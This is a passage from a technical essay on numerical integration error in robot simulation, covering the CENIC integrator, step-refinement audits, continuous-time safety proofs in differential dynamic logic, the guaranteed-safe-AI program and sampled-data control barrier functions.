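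If the estimated error $e$ exceeds the user's target $\varepsilon$, CENIC rejects the step and tries again with a shorter one. Otherwise it continues from the result of the two half steps. The error of a single step grows with the square of $h$, so the suggested new length is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h\sqrt{\varepsilon/e}.$$

For a target of 0.1 mm, that is 6.3 ms. CENIC uses 90% of the suggested length as a precaution, and it never lengthens a step more than fivefold at once. Each attempt requires solving for contact three times and running collision detection twice.

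The target limits the estimated error of each step. Errors still accumulate, and chaotic contact amplifies them, so the target does not bound the error after ten seconds. Proving such a bound requires the enclosures discussed later.

Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a scene with many thin parts. A person steered a real two-armed robot that dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tipped the bin out over a wire dish rack. They replayed the recorded arm motion in simulation, with these results:

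| Setting | Simulation speed (% of real time) | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step, 20 ms | 102 | Yes |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180 | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43 | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21 | No |
| Error control, accuracy 0.1 | 218 | Yes |
| Error control, accuracy 0.01 | 463 | Yes |
| Error control, accuracy 0.001 | 342 | No |
| Error control, accuracy 0.0001 | 132 | No |

Among the settings without visible artifacts, the fastest with error control ran 16 times as fast as the fixed step, because it could take long steps while the objects lay still and short ones while they tumbled onto the rack. The simulated objects did not land exactly where the real ones had, which Kurtz and Castro attributed to chaos and to replaying the motion without feedback. But the simulated robot never dropped an object or missed a grasp unless the real one had too.

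Looking only for visible errors is a weak audit, because a policy can exploit an error of half a millimeter per step. In another of their tests, a gripper held a small peg by friction while it slid down and hit the ground. At an accuracy setting of 0.001, an explicit third-order Runge–Kutta integrator with error control produced motion that looked right but noisy contact forces, and later in the run the gripper dropped the peg. With CENIC at the same setting, the gripper held the peg and the forces were smooth. Plotting contact forces is therefore worthwhile even when the animation looks fine.

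The accuracy a simulation needs also depends on what the user wants to know. For a block on a conveyor belt that moves back and forth, with different friction for sticking and sliding, an accuracy of 0.00001 was enough to show the block catching on the belt. The sudden change in force as sliding stopped appeared only at 0.00000001.

Kurtz and Castro tested energy conservation by dropping a ball with no damping from a height of 1 m and letting it bounce 11 times in ten seconds. CENIC lost energy in proportion to the step. The step varies with the square root of the error target, so cutting the loss to a tenth requires a target 100 times as strict. A second-order version of CENIC lost much less energy at small steps, but it was less stable, which made it 5 to 20 times slower in a scene with 20 stiff objects. Kurtz and Castro chose the first-order version, arguing that robotics rarely needs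 strict energy conservation. That is reasonable for moving dishes, but when a policy is suspected of harvesting energy, the weaker conservation is a reason to tighten the error target and keep checking the energy balance.

Their comparison with other simulators is less informative about accuracy. They dropped a model of the quadruped Spot, with its motors off, using a 1 ms step. It sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground in MuJoCo, which used 7,613 solver iterations in total, and 6.4 mm in CENIC, which used 9,056. CENIC ran with a fixed step here, so error control did not affect the result. Each simulator used its own default contact settings, and softer contact alone would make the model sink deeper. Repeating the MuJoCo run at 0.5 ms with the contact parameters held fixed would show how much of the 3.1 cm comes from the time step. Kurtz and Castro present the comparison as a test of speed and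 leave a full analysis of quality to later work.

They also warn that thin objects can overlap in CENIC. Stricter accuracy targets tend to remove the overlap. They suggest treating the accuracy setting roughly as a length in meters and making it slightly smaller than the smallest feature that matters, which means about 0.001 for a 2 mm wire.

Drake's *CenicIntegrator Class Template Reference* documents the integrator as part of the simulator, so others can use it. No independent evaluation seems to have appeared yet, so the evidence for its speed and accuracy comes from its developers, who also call for systematic comparisons with hardware. A user can run the same Drake model through CENIC twice, once with fixed steps and once with error control. If the suspicious behavior appears in only one run, the contact model did not cause the difference.

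### Is accuracy worth the computing time?

Many robotics engineers would rather use the extra computation to gather more training experience, because a simulator produces far less experience per hour when its steps are eight times shorter. The real robot's friction, mass and motor delays may also be uncertain by tens of percent, which makes a numerical error of 1% look unimportant. Engineers usually handle this uncertainty with domain randomization, which varies such parameters during training so that the policy learns to cope with the variation, and then test the policy on hardware.

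Results with walking robots support this. According to *Physical AI*, policies trained entirely in simulation, with randomized dynamics and learned motor models, now routinely walk on real robots without further training. Running the simulations on graphics processors made this approach practical by speeding up training a hundredfold or more. *Physical AI* describes manipulation as harder because simulated contact, deformation and vision all differ from reality, and transferring manipulation policies to real robots typically requires some real data.

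Moving policies between physics engines also suggests that the model often matters more than the integrator. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies on existing versions of five standard tasks and tested them in versions built on other engines. They trained 100 policies with different random seeds for each combination of task and algorithm. One task was cart-pole, in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. With the learning algorithm PPO, the average scores out of 200 were:

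| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in OpenAI Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| OpenAI Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The task involves no collisions, and its motion is smooth and slow, so time-step errors are small. Differences in mass, motor strength or control period are more plausible causes of the poor transfer. All of these policies would have passed a refinement test.

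Transfer could also work in only one direction. On a similar pendulum task, policies trained in MuJoCo with the algorithm TD3 averaged 112 in Bullet, but those trained in Bullet averaged 2 in MuJoCo. With another algorithm, DDPG, policies trained in MuJoCo scored 17 there and 105 in Bullet. The higher score in Bullet suggests that its version of the task was easier. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro also found large differences between seeds, so testing a single policy in another engine provides little evidence.

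A policy's failure in a second engine is therefore weak evidence of an exploit. Success is more informative if the second engine handles contact differently, because it can then rule out errors that remain as the time step shrinks, such as gliding. Moving a policy from MuJoCo to Drake's SAP solver would not rule out gliding, since both produce it. Moving between Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART has a similar limitation, because they use the same type of solver by default. The engineer should also match the masses, motor limits and control period before comparing results.

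Randomizing friction and mass does little to stop a policy from exploiting discretization errors. If a solver throws overlapping bodies apart, it does so across the usual range of both parameters, and the policy can learn to use the push throughout that range. Randomizing the physics step during training might help, because an exploit that depends on one step size would fail at others. But it would not remove an error shared by all the step sizes.

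An audit doesn't have to slow down training. Suppose a coarse simulation has produced a million trajectories. Rerunning a thousand of them at the original step and after three halvings takes as many physics steps as 15,000 coarse trajectories, or 1.5% of the original work. The engineer can train with the coarse step and reserve the finer steps for behaviors worth keeping. *Physical AI* makes the related point that the useful measure of throughput is the number of trajectories that pass the quality checks, which frame rates don't measure.

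The coarse step can be closer to reality when the simulator's parameters were fitted at that step. Suppose a joint has a servo stiffness of 100 N·m/rad and real damping of 0.8 N·m·s/rad. With a 5 ms step, implicit Euler adds 0.5 of numerical damping, so an engineer who adjusts the simulator until it matches the robot will enter 0.3 for the joint's damping. At 1 ms, the integrator adds only 0.1, and the total drops to 0.4, half the real damping. A good policy may then fail the refinement test because the fitted damping compensated for the numerical error at the larger step. The engineer has to fit the damping again at the smaller step before repeating the test.

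Hardware trials catch errors of every kind, including those that no simulation contains. But they are slow, few in number and dangerous for some behaviors, and engineers can't tell from a fall alone whether the time step, the friction or the motor model was at fault. *Physical AI* adds that trials used to select a policy can't also certify it. Shrinking the time step before the first trial takes little effort. It helps rule out one possible cause of failure and keeps policies that would fail for purely numerical reasons off the robot.

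## Stating what a continuous-time guarantee is about

A refinement test compares a handful of runs, so it can't establish a claim such as "the arm never enters the operator's space", which covers every starting state, every allowed command and every instant. That claim needs a proof, and a proof applies only to the equations it starts from. If those equations are the simulator's update rule, the result holds only for the states the program computes.

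### A proof about the wrong equations

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, uses a particle that circles the origin of a plane:

$$\dot{x} = ux + y, \qquad \dot{y} = -x + uy.$$

The particle spirals inward if $u$ is negative and outward if $u$ is positive, because

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2u(x^2 + y^2).$$

Suppose the particle starts on the circle of radius 1, and the disk inside that circle is the safe region. With $u = 0.005$ per second, the particle's exact trajectory leaves the disk at once, and its distance from the center reaches 1.65 after 100 seconds.

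By the earlier formula for hidden growth, implicit Euler multiplies the squared radius in each step by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - hu)^2 + h^2}.$$

With a step of 0.1 s, this factor is 0.991, so a one-line proof shows that the simulated particle never leaves the disk. The proof is correct, but the continuous system is unsafe. Conversely, with $u = 0$ the exact particle stays on the circle forever, while explicit Euler moves the simulated one out of the disk, just as it added energy to the mass on a spring.

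Shrinking the step doesn't settle the matter quickly. For implicit Euler with $u = 0.005$, the results are:

| Physics step | Radius after 100 s | Inside the disk? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.05 s | 0.14 | Yes |
| 0.025 s | 0.47 | Yes |
| 0.0125 s | 0.88 | Yes |
| 0.00625 s | 1.21 | No |
| Exact solution | 1.65 | No |

An auditor who halved the step three times and compared only the last column would pass the system. The large changes in the radii are a warning, and extrapolating the growth rate from the third and fourth runs gives the correct 0.005 per second. But extrapolation assumes that the error keeps shrinking in the same way at untested step sizes, and it covers only one starting state. Agreement between runs as the step shrinks is good evidence that a result is real, but it becomes part of a proof only with a proven bound on the remaining error, which the enclosures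 discussed later provide.

### What the model has to supply

A continuous-time proof needs five things from the model:

1. Equations that define the motion between steps. "Clear 20% of the overlap per step" defines nothing at half a step. A contact stiffness and a damping coefficient do.
2. A solution that lasts as long as the claim. The equation $\dot{x} = x^2$, started at $x = 1$, has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite after one second. Explicit Euler with a step of 0.1 s passes that moment with an ordinary finite number.
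3. Either a single solution or a description of all of them. Started at zero, $\dot{x} = 2\sqrt{x}$ allows $x$ to stay at zero, but also to leave at any moment and grow as the square of the time since. Explicit Euler stays at zero at every step size, so a refinement test would show perfect agreement and miss every solution that moves. A finite $L$, the earlier measure of how sharply the rate of change depends on the state, rules this out. Here $L$ is infinite at zero.
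4. Bounds on derivatives over the whole operating region, such as the highest acceleration of each joint in any allowed pose and with any allowed load. These limit how far the motion can stray between two samples.
5. The controller as it will run, including its sampling, its hold and its delay. A proof for feedback that acts continuously doesn't cover a policy that reads its sensors every 20 ms.

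The last item is easy to overlook. Kurtz and Castro describe controllers by differentiable functions of the robot's state and the controller's own state. The output of a policy with a zero-order hold jumps at every decision, so it doesn't fit that description. A proof can instead treat each control period as a separate problem with a constant input. If commands arrive late, the state must also include the commands sent but not yet applied.

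### Where rigid contact breaks the conditions

A rigid ball that hits the floor at 1 m/s and leaves at 0.8 m/s changes its velocity instantaneously. Its acceleration at that instant is undefined, so the differential equation needs a separate rule for the jump.

Friction causes a deeper problem. In 1895 the mathematician Paul Painlevé began to publish simple examples in which rigid bodies with Coulomb friction have no possible next motion, or several. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, review the best-known case, a falling rod whose lower tip slides along the floor ahead of the rod's center. Let $\theta$ be the rod's angle to the floor, $\ell$ the distance from its center of mass to the tip, and $\lambda \ge 0$ the force with which the floor pushes up. For a uniform rod, the upward acceleration of the tip is

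$$\ddot{y} = b + p\,\frac{\lambda}{m}, \qquad b = \ell\dot{\theta}^2\sin\theta - g, \qquad p = 1 + 3\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta - \mu\sin\theta).$$

Normally $p$ is positive, and the floor pushes just hard enough to keep the tip from sinking. But friction also turns the rod, and this rotation can drive the tip downward. With a friction coefficient of 1.5 and an angle of 63 degrees, $p$ is −0.2, so a harder push from the floor increases the tip's downward acceleration.

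If the rod isn't rotating, $b$ is −9.8 m/s². The tip enters the floor without a contact force, and a contact force makes it enter sooner, so no value of $\lambda$ solves the equations. If the rod rotates fast enough to make $b$ equal to +1 m/s², the equations have two solutions. The tip can lift off without any contact force, or it can stay on the floor with a force of 5 N per kilogram.

A uniform rod needs a friction coefficient above 4/3 for this, which few materials reach. But the threshold is lower when more of the rod's mass is near its center. It falls to about 0.41 for a rod whose radius of gyration, a measure of how widely its mass is spread, is a fifth of $\ell$. Champneys and Várkonyi connect the paradox to the way robot arms and chalk judder when pushed across a rough surface.

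Such states can exist without a motion ever reaching them. The review describes a result by Génot and Brogliato that a uniform rod sliding with a friction coefficient below about 1.54 always lifts off before $p$ reaches zero. Above that value, a narrow range of starting conditions leads to a state called dynamic jam, where $b$ and $p$ reach zero together and it is unclear what happens next. A proof can therefore sometimes avoid the paradox by showing that the robot never reaches the states where it occurs.

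A simulation shows little sign of the paradox, because an impulse-based solver can stop the tip's sliding within one step and continue with the next state. Kurtz and Castro point out that theory resolves the paradox similarly, by allowing velocities to jump even without a collision. However, Várkonyi (2016) found in *Dynamics of mechanical systems with multiple sliding contacts* that such impulses do not resolve every case when a body slides on several contacts.

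Bouncing can make the model fail even without friction. Suppose a ball leaves the floor at 1 m/s and keeps 80% of its speed at each bounce. Its flights last 0.204 s, 0.163 s, 0.130 s and so on, and these infinitely many flights add up to 1.02 s. Infinitely many impacts in a finite time are called Zeno behavior. A proof that proceeds bounce by bounce covers only the motion before 1.02 s, so the model needs another rule, such as "the ball then rests". Champneys and Várkonyi also describe reverse chatter, in which a body in steady contact starts to bounce in ever larger hops. Rigid-body theory doesn't determine which of many such motions follows.

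### Compliant contact, inclusions and hybrid automata

Compliant contact combines penalty contact with regularized friction, so the forces vary continuously with the state and the motion follows an ordinary differential equation. Kurtz and Castro require smooth shapes, such as spheres and capsules, for point contact, but contact that spreads pressure over a patch can use any shape.

The resulting $L$ is very large. In their basic friction law, friction reaches 71% of its limit at a sliding speed of 0.1 mm/s. For a 1 kg foot with a friction coefficient of 0.5, $L$ is then about 49,000 per second, and the factor $e^{Lt}$ in the earlier error bound doubles every 14 microseconds. Compliance also leaves some ambiguities. Champneys and Várkonyi find that making the contact increasingly stiff, while allowing impacts without collision, resolves all but exceptional cases of the single-contact problem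 in a plane. Dynamic jam and reverse chatter remain ambiguous.

A differential inclusion gives a set of possible rates of change instead of one:

$$\dot{x} \in F(x).$$

For a foot at rest, the set contains every friction force from $-\mu f_n$ to $\mu f_n$. The proof must hold for every solution, so the solution doesn't need to be unique. The set can also include uncertainty, such as a friction coefficient anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the set is too wide, it allows motions the robot can't make, and the proof may fail even if the robot is safe. A differential inclusion with bounded rates can't represent a jump in velocity, so rigid impacts require an extended version.

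A hybrid automaton represents jumps directly. It consists of modes, each with its own differential equation, plus conditions for switching between modes and rules for resetting the state at a switch. A bouncing ball needs one mode, flight, and one reset that reverses and reduces the velocity. A four-footed robot whose feet can each be in the air, sticking or sliding has 81 modes. Zeno behavior is still possible, so the proof has to rule it out or the model has to define what happens afterward.

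Many safety claims don't need any of this. If the claim is that an arm never touches a person, for example, the equations only need to be valid until the first touch.

### Proving a property at every instant

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for stating claims about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs in it. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains all of the notation below except the first line, which Ishii explains:

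| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| $u := *$ | Give $u$ any value |
| $?Q$ | Discard the run unless $Q$ is true |
| $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ | Follow the differential equation for any length of time while $Q$ stays true |
| $\alpha^*$ | Repeat $\alpha$ any finite number of times |
| $[\alpha]P$ | $P$ is true after every run of $\alpha$ |

The last line's claim about the end of a run covers every instant of the continuous motion, because a run may stop at any instant.

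Ishii states safety for the circling particle as follows, with a controller that may choose any $u$ that isn't positive:

$$x = 1 \wedge y = 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(u := *;\ ?u \le 0;\ \{x' = ux + y,\ y' = -x + uy\}\big)^*\big]\; x^2 + y^2 \le 1.$$

The proof is short:

1. The particle starts inside the disk, since $1^2 + 0^2 \le 1$.
2. Choosing $u$ doesn't move the particle.
3. While the particle moves, $x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate $2u(x^2 + y^2)$, which is never positive when $u \le 0$. The particle therefore can't leave the disk.
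4. Every repetition starts and ends inside the disk, so by induction any number of repetitions does.

This involves no step size and doesn't require solving the equation. If the controller could also choose 0.005, the third part would correctly fail.

In this example the controller may wait any length of time between decisions. To give it a control period $T$, the model adds a clock that starts at zero after each decision and allows motion only while $t \le T$. The claim then covers decisions that come early, but not late ones. Ishii uses this clock for the part of Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving vehicles, that steers a car along a planned path. Autoware's default period is 0.03 s. One of the model's assumptions is

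$$AT \le v_h - v_l,$$

where $A$ is the highest acceleration and $v_l$ and $v_h$ are the limits of the target speed range. The car must not be able to cross the whole range within a single period. At 2 m/s², it gains 0.06 m/s.

The steering equations contain trigonometric functions that make proofs difficult, so Ishii proved safety for a simpler model that allows many possible commands. He then checked whether recorded drives in two simulators satisfied the simpler model's assumptions. The simulated car reached its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The proof covers continuous motion, but the evidence that it applies to the real software comes from logged, simulated drives. The model also assumes no delay between the controller reading the state and the command taking effect.

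Assumptions in a dL model can be easy to miss. Platzer's bouncing ball follows $\{x' = v,\ v' = -g\ \&\ x \ge 0\}$, and one property to prove is that the ball stays above the floor. The condition $x \ge 0$ already guarantees this, so the proof is no evidence against tunneling. Also, $\alpha^*$ allows only finitely many repetitions, so a ball that loses speed at each bounce never gets past its Zeno time, and the proof covers nothing after that. A reviewer should treat every test and condition on the motion as an assumption about the real machine.

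### Learned world models

A learned world model is usually a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If it predicts only at a fixed time step, it doesn't define any motion between steps, so a continuous-time claim about it has no meaning.

Even perfect predictions of the sampled states don't guarantee that a system respects a limit between samples. Suppose a cart starts at position zero with a velocity of 0.2 m/s, and every 20 ms its controller sets the acceleration to $-2v/T$, where $v$ is the current velocity and $T$ is the 20 ms period. The velocity reverses in each period, and the cart is back at exactly zero at every sample. Between samples it moves 1 mm away from zero, to alternating sides. A network that learned this motion from the samples would correctly predict a position of zero at every sample. A proof about the network would show that the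 cart respects a limit of 0.5 mm, but the real cart breaks that limit 50 times per second.

Some models learn a differential equation instead, with a network that outputs the rate of change. If the network is smooth, the equation has one solution through each state for as long as the solution lasts, and a proof can cover every instant. But the training data are samples, and different equations can match them equally well, just as a 45 Hz vibration sampled at 50 Hz looks like one at 5 Hz. The network can also learn to compensate for the error of the integrator used in training, as the fitted joint damping did. Suppose a quantity decays at 10 per second and training uses explicit Euler with a 0.1 s step. The network then matches the data perfectly with a decay rate of 6.3 per second. Its predictions get worse when it is rerun with a smaller step, which reveals the mistake.

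Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learned models that people can analyze formally, and cites work that measures the error introduced by simplifying them. *AI and World Models* (2026) rejects neural networks for this purpose and calls for symbolic methods or conventional software. A continuous-time proof doesn't require that restriction, because a trained network is a mathematical function that a proof can use like any other, though proofs about large networks are hard.

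### The guaranteed-safe-AI program

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for such proofs. It proposes giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks one against the other. The world model must predict the consequences of the AI's outputs in enough detail to express the specification. It should cover all relevant future effects, overestimating the possibilities where necessary, and represent its own uncertainty. People should be able to audit the model or monitor it during use.

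Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, and level 4 is a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no model because the specification covers all possible worlds. A fixed-step neural network would be at level 1.

They don't explicitly require continuous time, but a specification that covers every instant needs a model that does too. Their simplest treatment of model error counts steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy proven safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1 - \epsilon)^n$. At 50 steps per second and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this bound is about 84% after an hour. If the model has states only at its steps, the bound doesn't cover what happens between them.

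*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but says they remain challenging to construct. Britain's research funding agency ARIA supports such work through its Safeguarded AI programme. In 2025, the programme stopped funding specialized AI and extended the use of its tools from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that it did so because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

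Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, still calls for models that mix discrete control with continuous dynamics, and lists hybrid automata among the existing languages for them. But it focuses first on cybersecurity, with robots and other physical systems to come later, as the tools mature. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports Dalrymple's warning that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

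Critics doubt that the world model can support a guarantee. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the program, calls it "risible" to claim that useful, sound approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because a guarantee holds only relative to a model, and monitoring can reveal when the model stops matching the machine. Ishii uses monitoring for this purpose.

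*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that every sound verification system has limits that more computing power can't remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. This rules out a universal verifier but not proofs about particular systems, such as the circling particle.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection matters more for robots, and how much it matters depends on the claim being proved. Engineers can measure and bound an arm's masses, lengths and torque limits, so a proof that the arm stays out of a marked zone can rest on a credible model. A proof that a walking robot never falls would also need bounds on the friction under every foot, which nobody can measure in advance.

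## Bounding what happens between samples

A bound on acceleration, one of the things a continuous-time proof needs, gives a simple formula for the worst violation between two samples. Let the safety function $s$ be the distance in meters between the arm and a forbidden zone, negative inside the zone. If $s$ is non-negative at two samples a time $T$ apart, and its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, then at every instant between them

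$$s(t) \ge -\frac{MT^2}{8}.$$

To prove this, let $t$ run from 0 to $T$ and define

$$q(t) = s(t) + \frac{M}{2}\,t(T - t).$$

The added term has second derivative $-M$, so $q''$ is never positive and the graph of $q$ never falls below the line joining its endpoints. At both endpoints, $q$ equals $s$, which is non-negative there, so $q$ is non-negative throughout. Therefore $s(t) \ge -\tfrac{M}{2}t(T-t)$, where $t(T-t)$ is at most $T^2/4$.

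With $M$ = 5 m/s², the arm can enter the zone by at most 0.25 mm between samples 20 ms apart, but by up to 25 mm if they are 0.2 s apart. No smaller bound can follow from the same information, because the cart from the last section, which was back at zero at every sample, reaches the bound exactly. With an acceleration of 20 m/s² and a control period of 20 ms, it got 1 mm away from zero between samples.

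If the controller keeps $s$ at or above $MT^2/8$ at every sample, $s$ never becomes negative, so the bound serves as a margin. But $M$ depends on the shape of the obstacle as well as on the motors. When a robot drives in a straight line at speed $v$ past a round post, the second derivative of its distance from the post is $v^2/r$ at the closest point, where $r$ is the distance to the post's axis. At 1 m/s and 0.2 m, that is 5 m/s², even though the robot isn't accelerating.

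### Thin obstacles

The margin fails for the earlier example of a ball flying at 20 m/s toward a wall 1 cm thick. The ball's distance to the nearest surface shrinks at 20 m/s until its center reaches the wall's mid-plane, then grows at 20 m/s. This rate changes instantly, so $M$ is infinite.

A smoother safety function makes $M$ finite but very large. Let $x$ be the distance of the ball's center from the mid-plane and $a$ = 2.5 cm the distance within which the ball overlaps the wall. The function

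$$s = \frac{x^2 - a^2}{2a}$$

is close to the true distance near the surface, and its second derivative is $v^2/a$ = 16,000 m/s². For samples 10 ms apart, the margin requires the center to be at least 10.3 cm from the mid-plane at every sample. This does rule out tunneling, since the ball would have to cover 20.6 cm in one period and covers only 20. But it closes off a region more than 20 cm thick around a 1 cm wall. A thinner wall hardly changes this clearance, which approaches half the distance the ball covers per sample.

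If the ball must stay on one side of the wall, a better safety function is the ball's signed distance from the near surface, which stays negative once the ball has crossed. The second derivative of this distance is the ball's acceleration, so the margin is small again. This doesn't work for a wire that a robot may pass on either side.

### Control barrier functions

The margin shows whether a sampled state is far enough from the boundary, but not which input keeps the next one there. A control barrier function provides a rule for choosing inputs. In continuous time, $s$ is such a function if every safe state has an available input for which

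$$\dot{s} \ge -\alpha(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. With $\alpha(s) = cs$, the value of $s$ can't fall faster than $e^{-ct}$, so it never becomes negative. A safety filter uses this condition to check a policy's output. If the policy's chosen input satisfies the condition, the filter passes it to the motors, and otherwise it substitutes the nearest input that does.

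In discrete time, the condition compares two successive samples:

$$s(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,s(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

If $s$ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative at every later sample. In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025) use this condition to build a safety filter for systems with unknown input delays. They warn that a controller may violate its constraints between updates if it checks them only at sampling instants.

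A single step shows how. A cart is 10 mm from a wall and approaches it at 0.5 m/s. The controller brakes at 5 m/s² and holds that input for 0.2 s:

$$s(0.2) = 0.010 - 0.5(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5)(0.2)^2 = 0.010\ \text{m}.$$

The cart ends where it started, so the step satisfies the discrete condition for every $\gamma$. Halfway through,

$$s(0.1) = 0.010 - 0.5(0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5)(0.1)^2 = -0.015\ \text{m},$$

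which is 15 mm inside the wall.

The continuous condition fails too if the filter checks it only at the samples. Suppose the controller sets the cart's velocity directly, with $c$ = 100 per second and a 20 ms control period. At 10 mm from the wall, the condition allows an approach at 1 m/s. Holding that velocity for 20 ms moves the cart 20 mm, so it ends 10 mm inside the wall.

### A margin for the held input

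One repair is to demand more at the sample than the continuous condition does:

$$\dot{s}(x_k) \ge -\alpha(s(x_k)) + \nu(T).$$

The extra term $\nu$ has to cover everything that can change while the zero-order hold keeps the input constant. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares four ways to calculate $\nu$.

The oldest, from work on robotic grasping, uses Lipschitz constants, which measure how sharply a function changes with the state, like $L$ in the earlier error bound. If $\Delta$ is the fastest possible change of the state, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ are sums of Lipschitz constants, the margin is

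$$\nu = \frac{l_1\Delta}{l_2}\left(e^{l_2T} - 1\right).$$

Breeden and colleagues first remove the exponential by using the fact that the state can't move farther than $T\Delta$ in one period, so $\nu = l_1T\Delta$ is enough. Their next version replaces the Lipschitz constants with the largest change in the condition over all states the system can reach within a period.

The last version starts from the discrete condition and uses a bound $M$ on the second derivative:

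$$\dot{s}(x_k) \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}\,s(x_k) + \frac{MT}{2}.$$

At a time $\tau$ after the sample, $s$ is at least $s(x_k) + \tau\dot{s}(x_k) - M\tau^2/2$. Inserting the condition gives

$$s(\tau) \ge \left(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\right)s(x_k) + \frac{M}{2}\,\tau(T - \tau).$$

Neither term is negative during the period, so the guarantee covers every instant. The second term is the possible dip from the elementary bound, now kept as a margin.

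Lipschitz margins can be larger than necessary, as the cart with direct velocity control shows. Its velocity is constant within each period, so the second derivative is zero and the last version adds no margin. With a top speed of 1 m/s and a 20 ms period, however, the margin $l_1T\Delta$ stops the cart from approaching once it is within 20 mm of the wall.

In simulation, Breeden and colleagues steered a vehicle around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table gives each margin, along with the depth of the zone next to the obstacle in which the vehicle may no longer move closer:

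| Basis of the margin | Margin at $T$ = 0.1 s | Depth at 0.1 s | Depth at 0.01 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants, exponential | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 |
| Lipschitz constants, linear | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Largest change over reachable states | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Second derivative | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 |

Each depth is the smallest that any choice of $\alpha$ allows. Shortening the period by a factor of ten makes the zone a hundred times thinner with the second-derivative margin, and ten times thinner with the two margins above it.

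With either Lipschitz margin, the vehicle turned away from its target. In a second test, only the second-derivative margin let the vehicle through a gap 0.3 units wide between two obstacles; with the other methods, it stopped. Breeden and colleagues also simulated a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument without pointing it at the sun. With three of the seven variants they tried, the instrument drifted away from the target direction. All of these tests used an exact model, so they compare how cautious the margins are but don't test whether the constants would be right for a real machine.

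### Predicting the next sample

Another approach is to predict the state at the end of the period and apply the condition there. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, predict it with one Runge–Kutta step, written $F$, and require

$$s(F(x_k, u)) \ge s(x_k) - T\alpha(s(x_k)).$$

The step must be accurate enough that its prediction depends on the input. If the input $u$ is an acceleration, an explicit Euler step predicts a position of $x + Tv$, which doesn't depend on $u$. The midpoint rule predicts $x + Tv + T^2u/2$, so the controller can account for the effect of $u$ on the position.

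This controller needs no margin or Lipschitz constants. Taylor and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics have finite Lipschitz constants and the input is bounded, then for any distance $R$ there is a control period below which the sampled states stay within $R$ of the safe set. Calculating such a period would still require knowing the Lipschitz constants.

The guarantee is also deliberately limited to the sampling instants. According to Taylor and colleagues, margins for the whole interval depend on constants that are hard to estimate, and overestimating them makes the controller very cautious. They add that violations between samples may be too small to detect at high sampling rates. The elementary bound supports this claim at 20 ms and 5 m/s², where the dip is at most a quarter of a millimeter, but not at some of the rates they tested.

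The simulations covered a single inverted pendulum with 11 control periods between 0.05 and 0.5 s, and a double one with periods between 0.01 and 0.1 s. The runs started from hundreds of different states and lasted 10 seconds each. The worst distance outside the safe set shrank once the period was short enough. But at 0.5 s, an angular acceleration of 5 rad/s² would allow a dip of 0.16 radians between samples, and one of the safe sets extended only 1 radian on either side of upright. Anyone using this method at a slow rate should therefore add $MT^2/8$ to the violation that remains at the samples.

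### Zero-order barrier functions

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, also compare $s$ at the two ends of a period, but add a reserve $\delta$ to cover the time between:

$$s(x_{k+1}) - s(x_k) \ge -\alpha(s(x_k)) + \delta.$$

They prove that if $\delta$ is large enough, the system is safe at all times. The condition can also include limits on the input. It uses no derivative of $s$, so an engineer doesn't need to know how many times to differentiate $s$ before the input appears.

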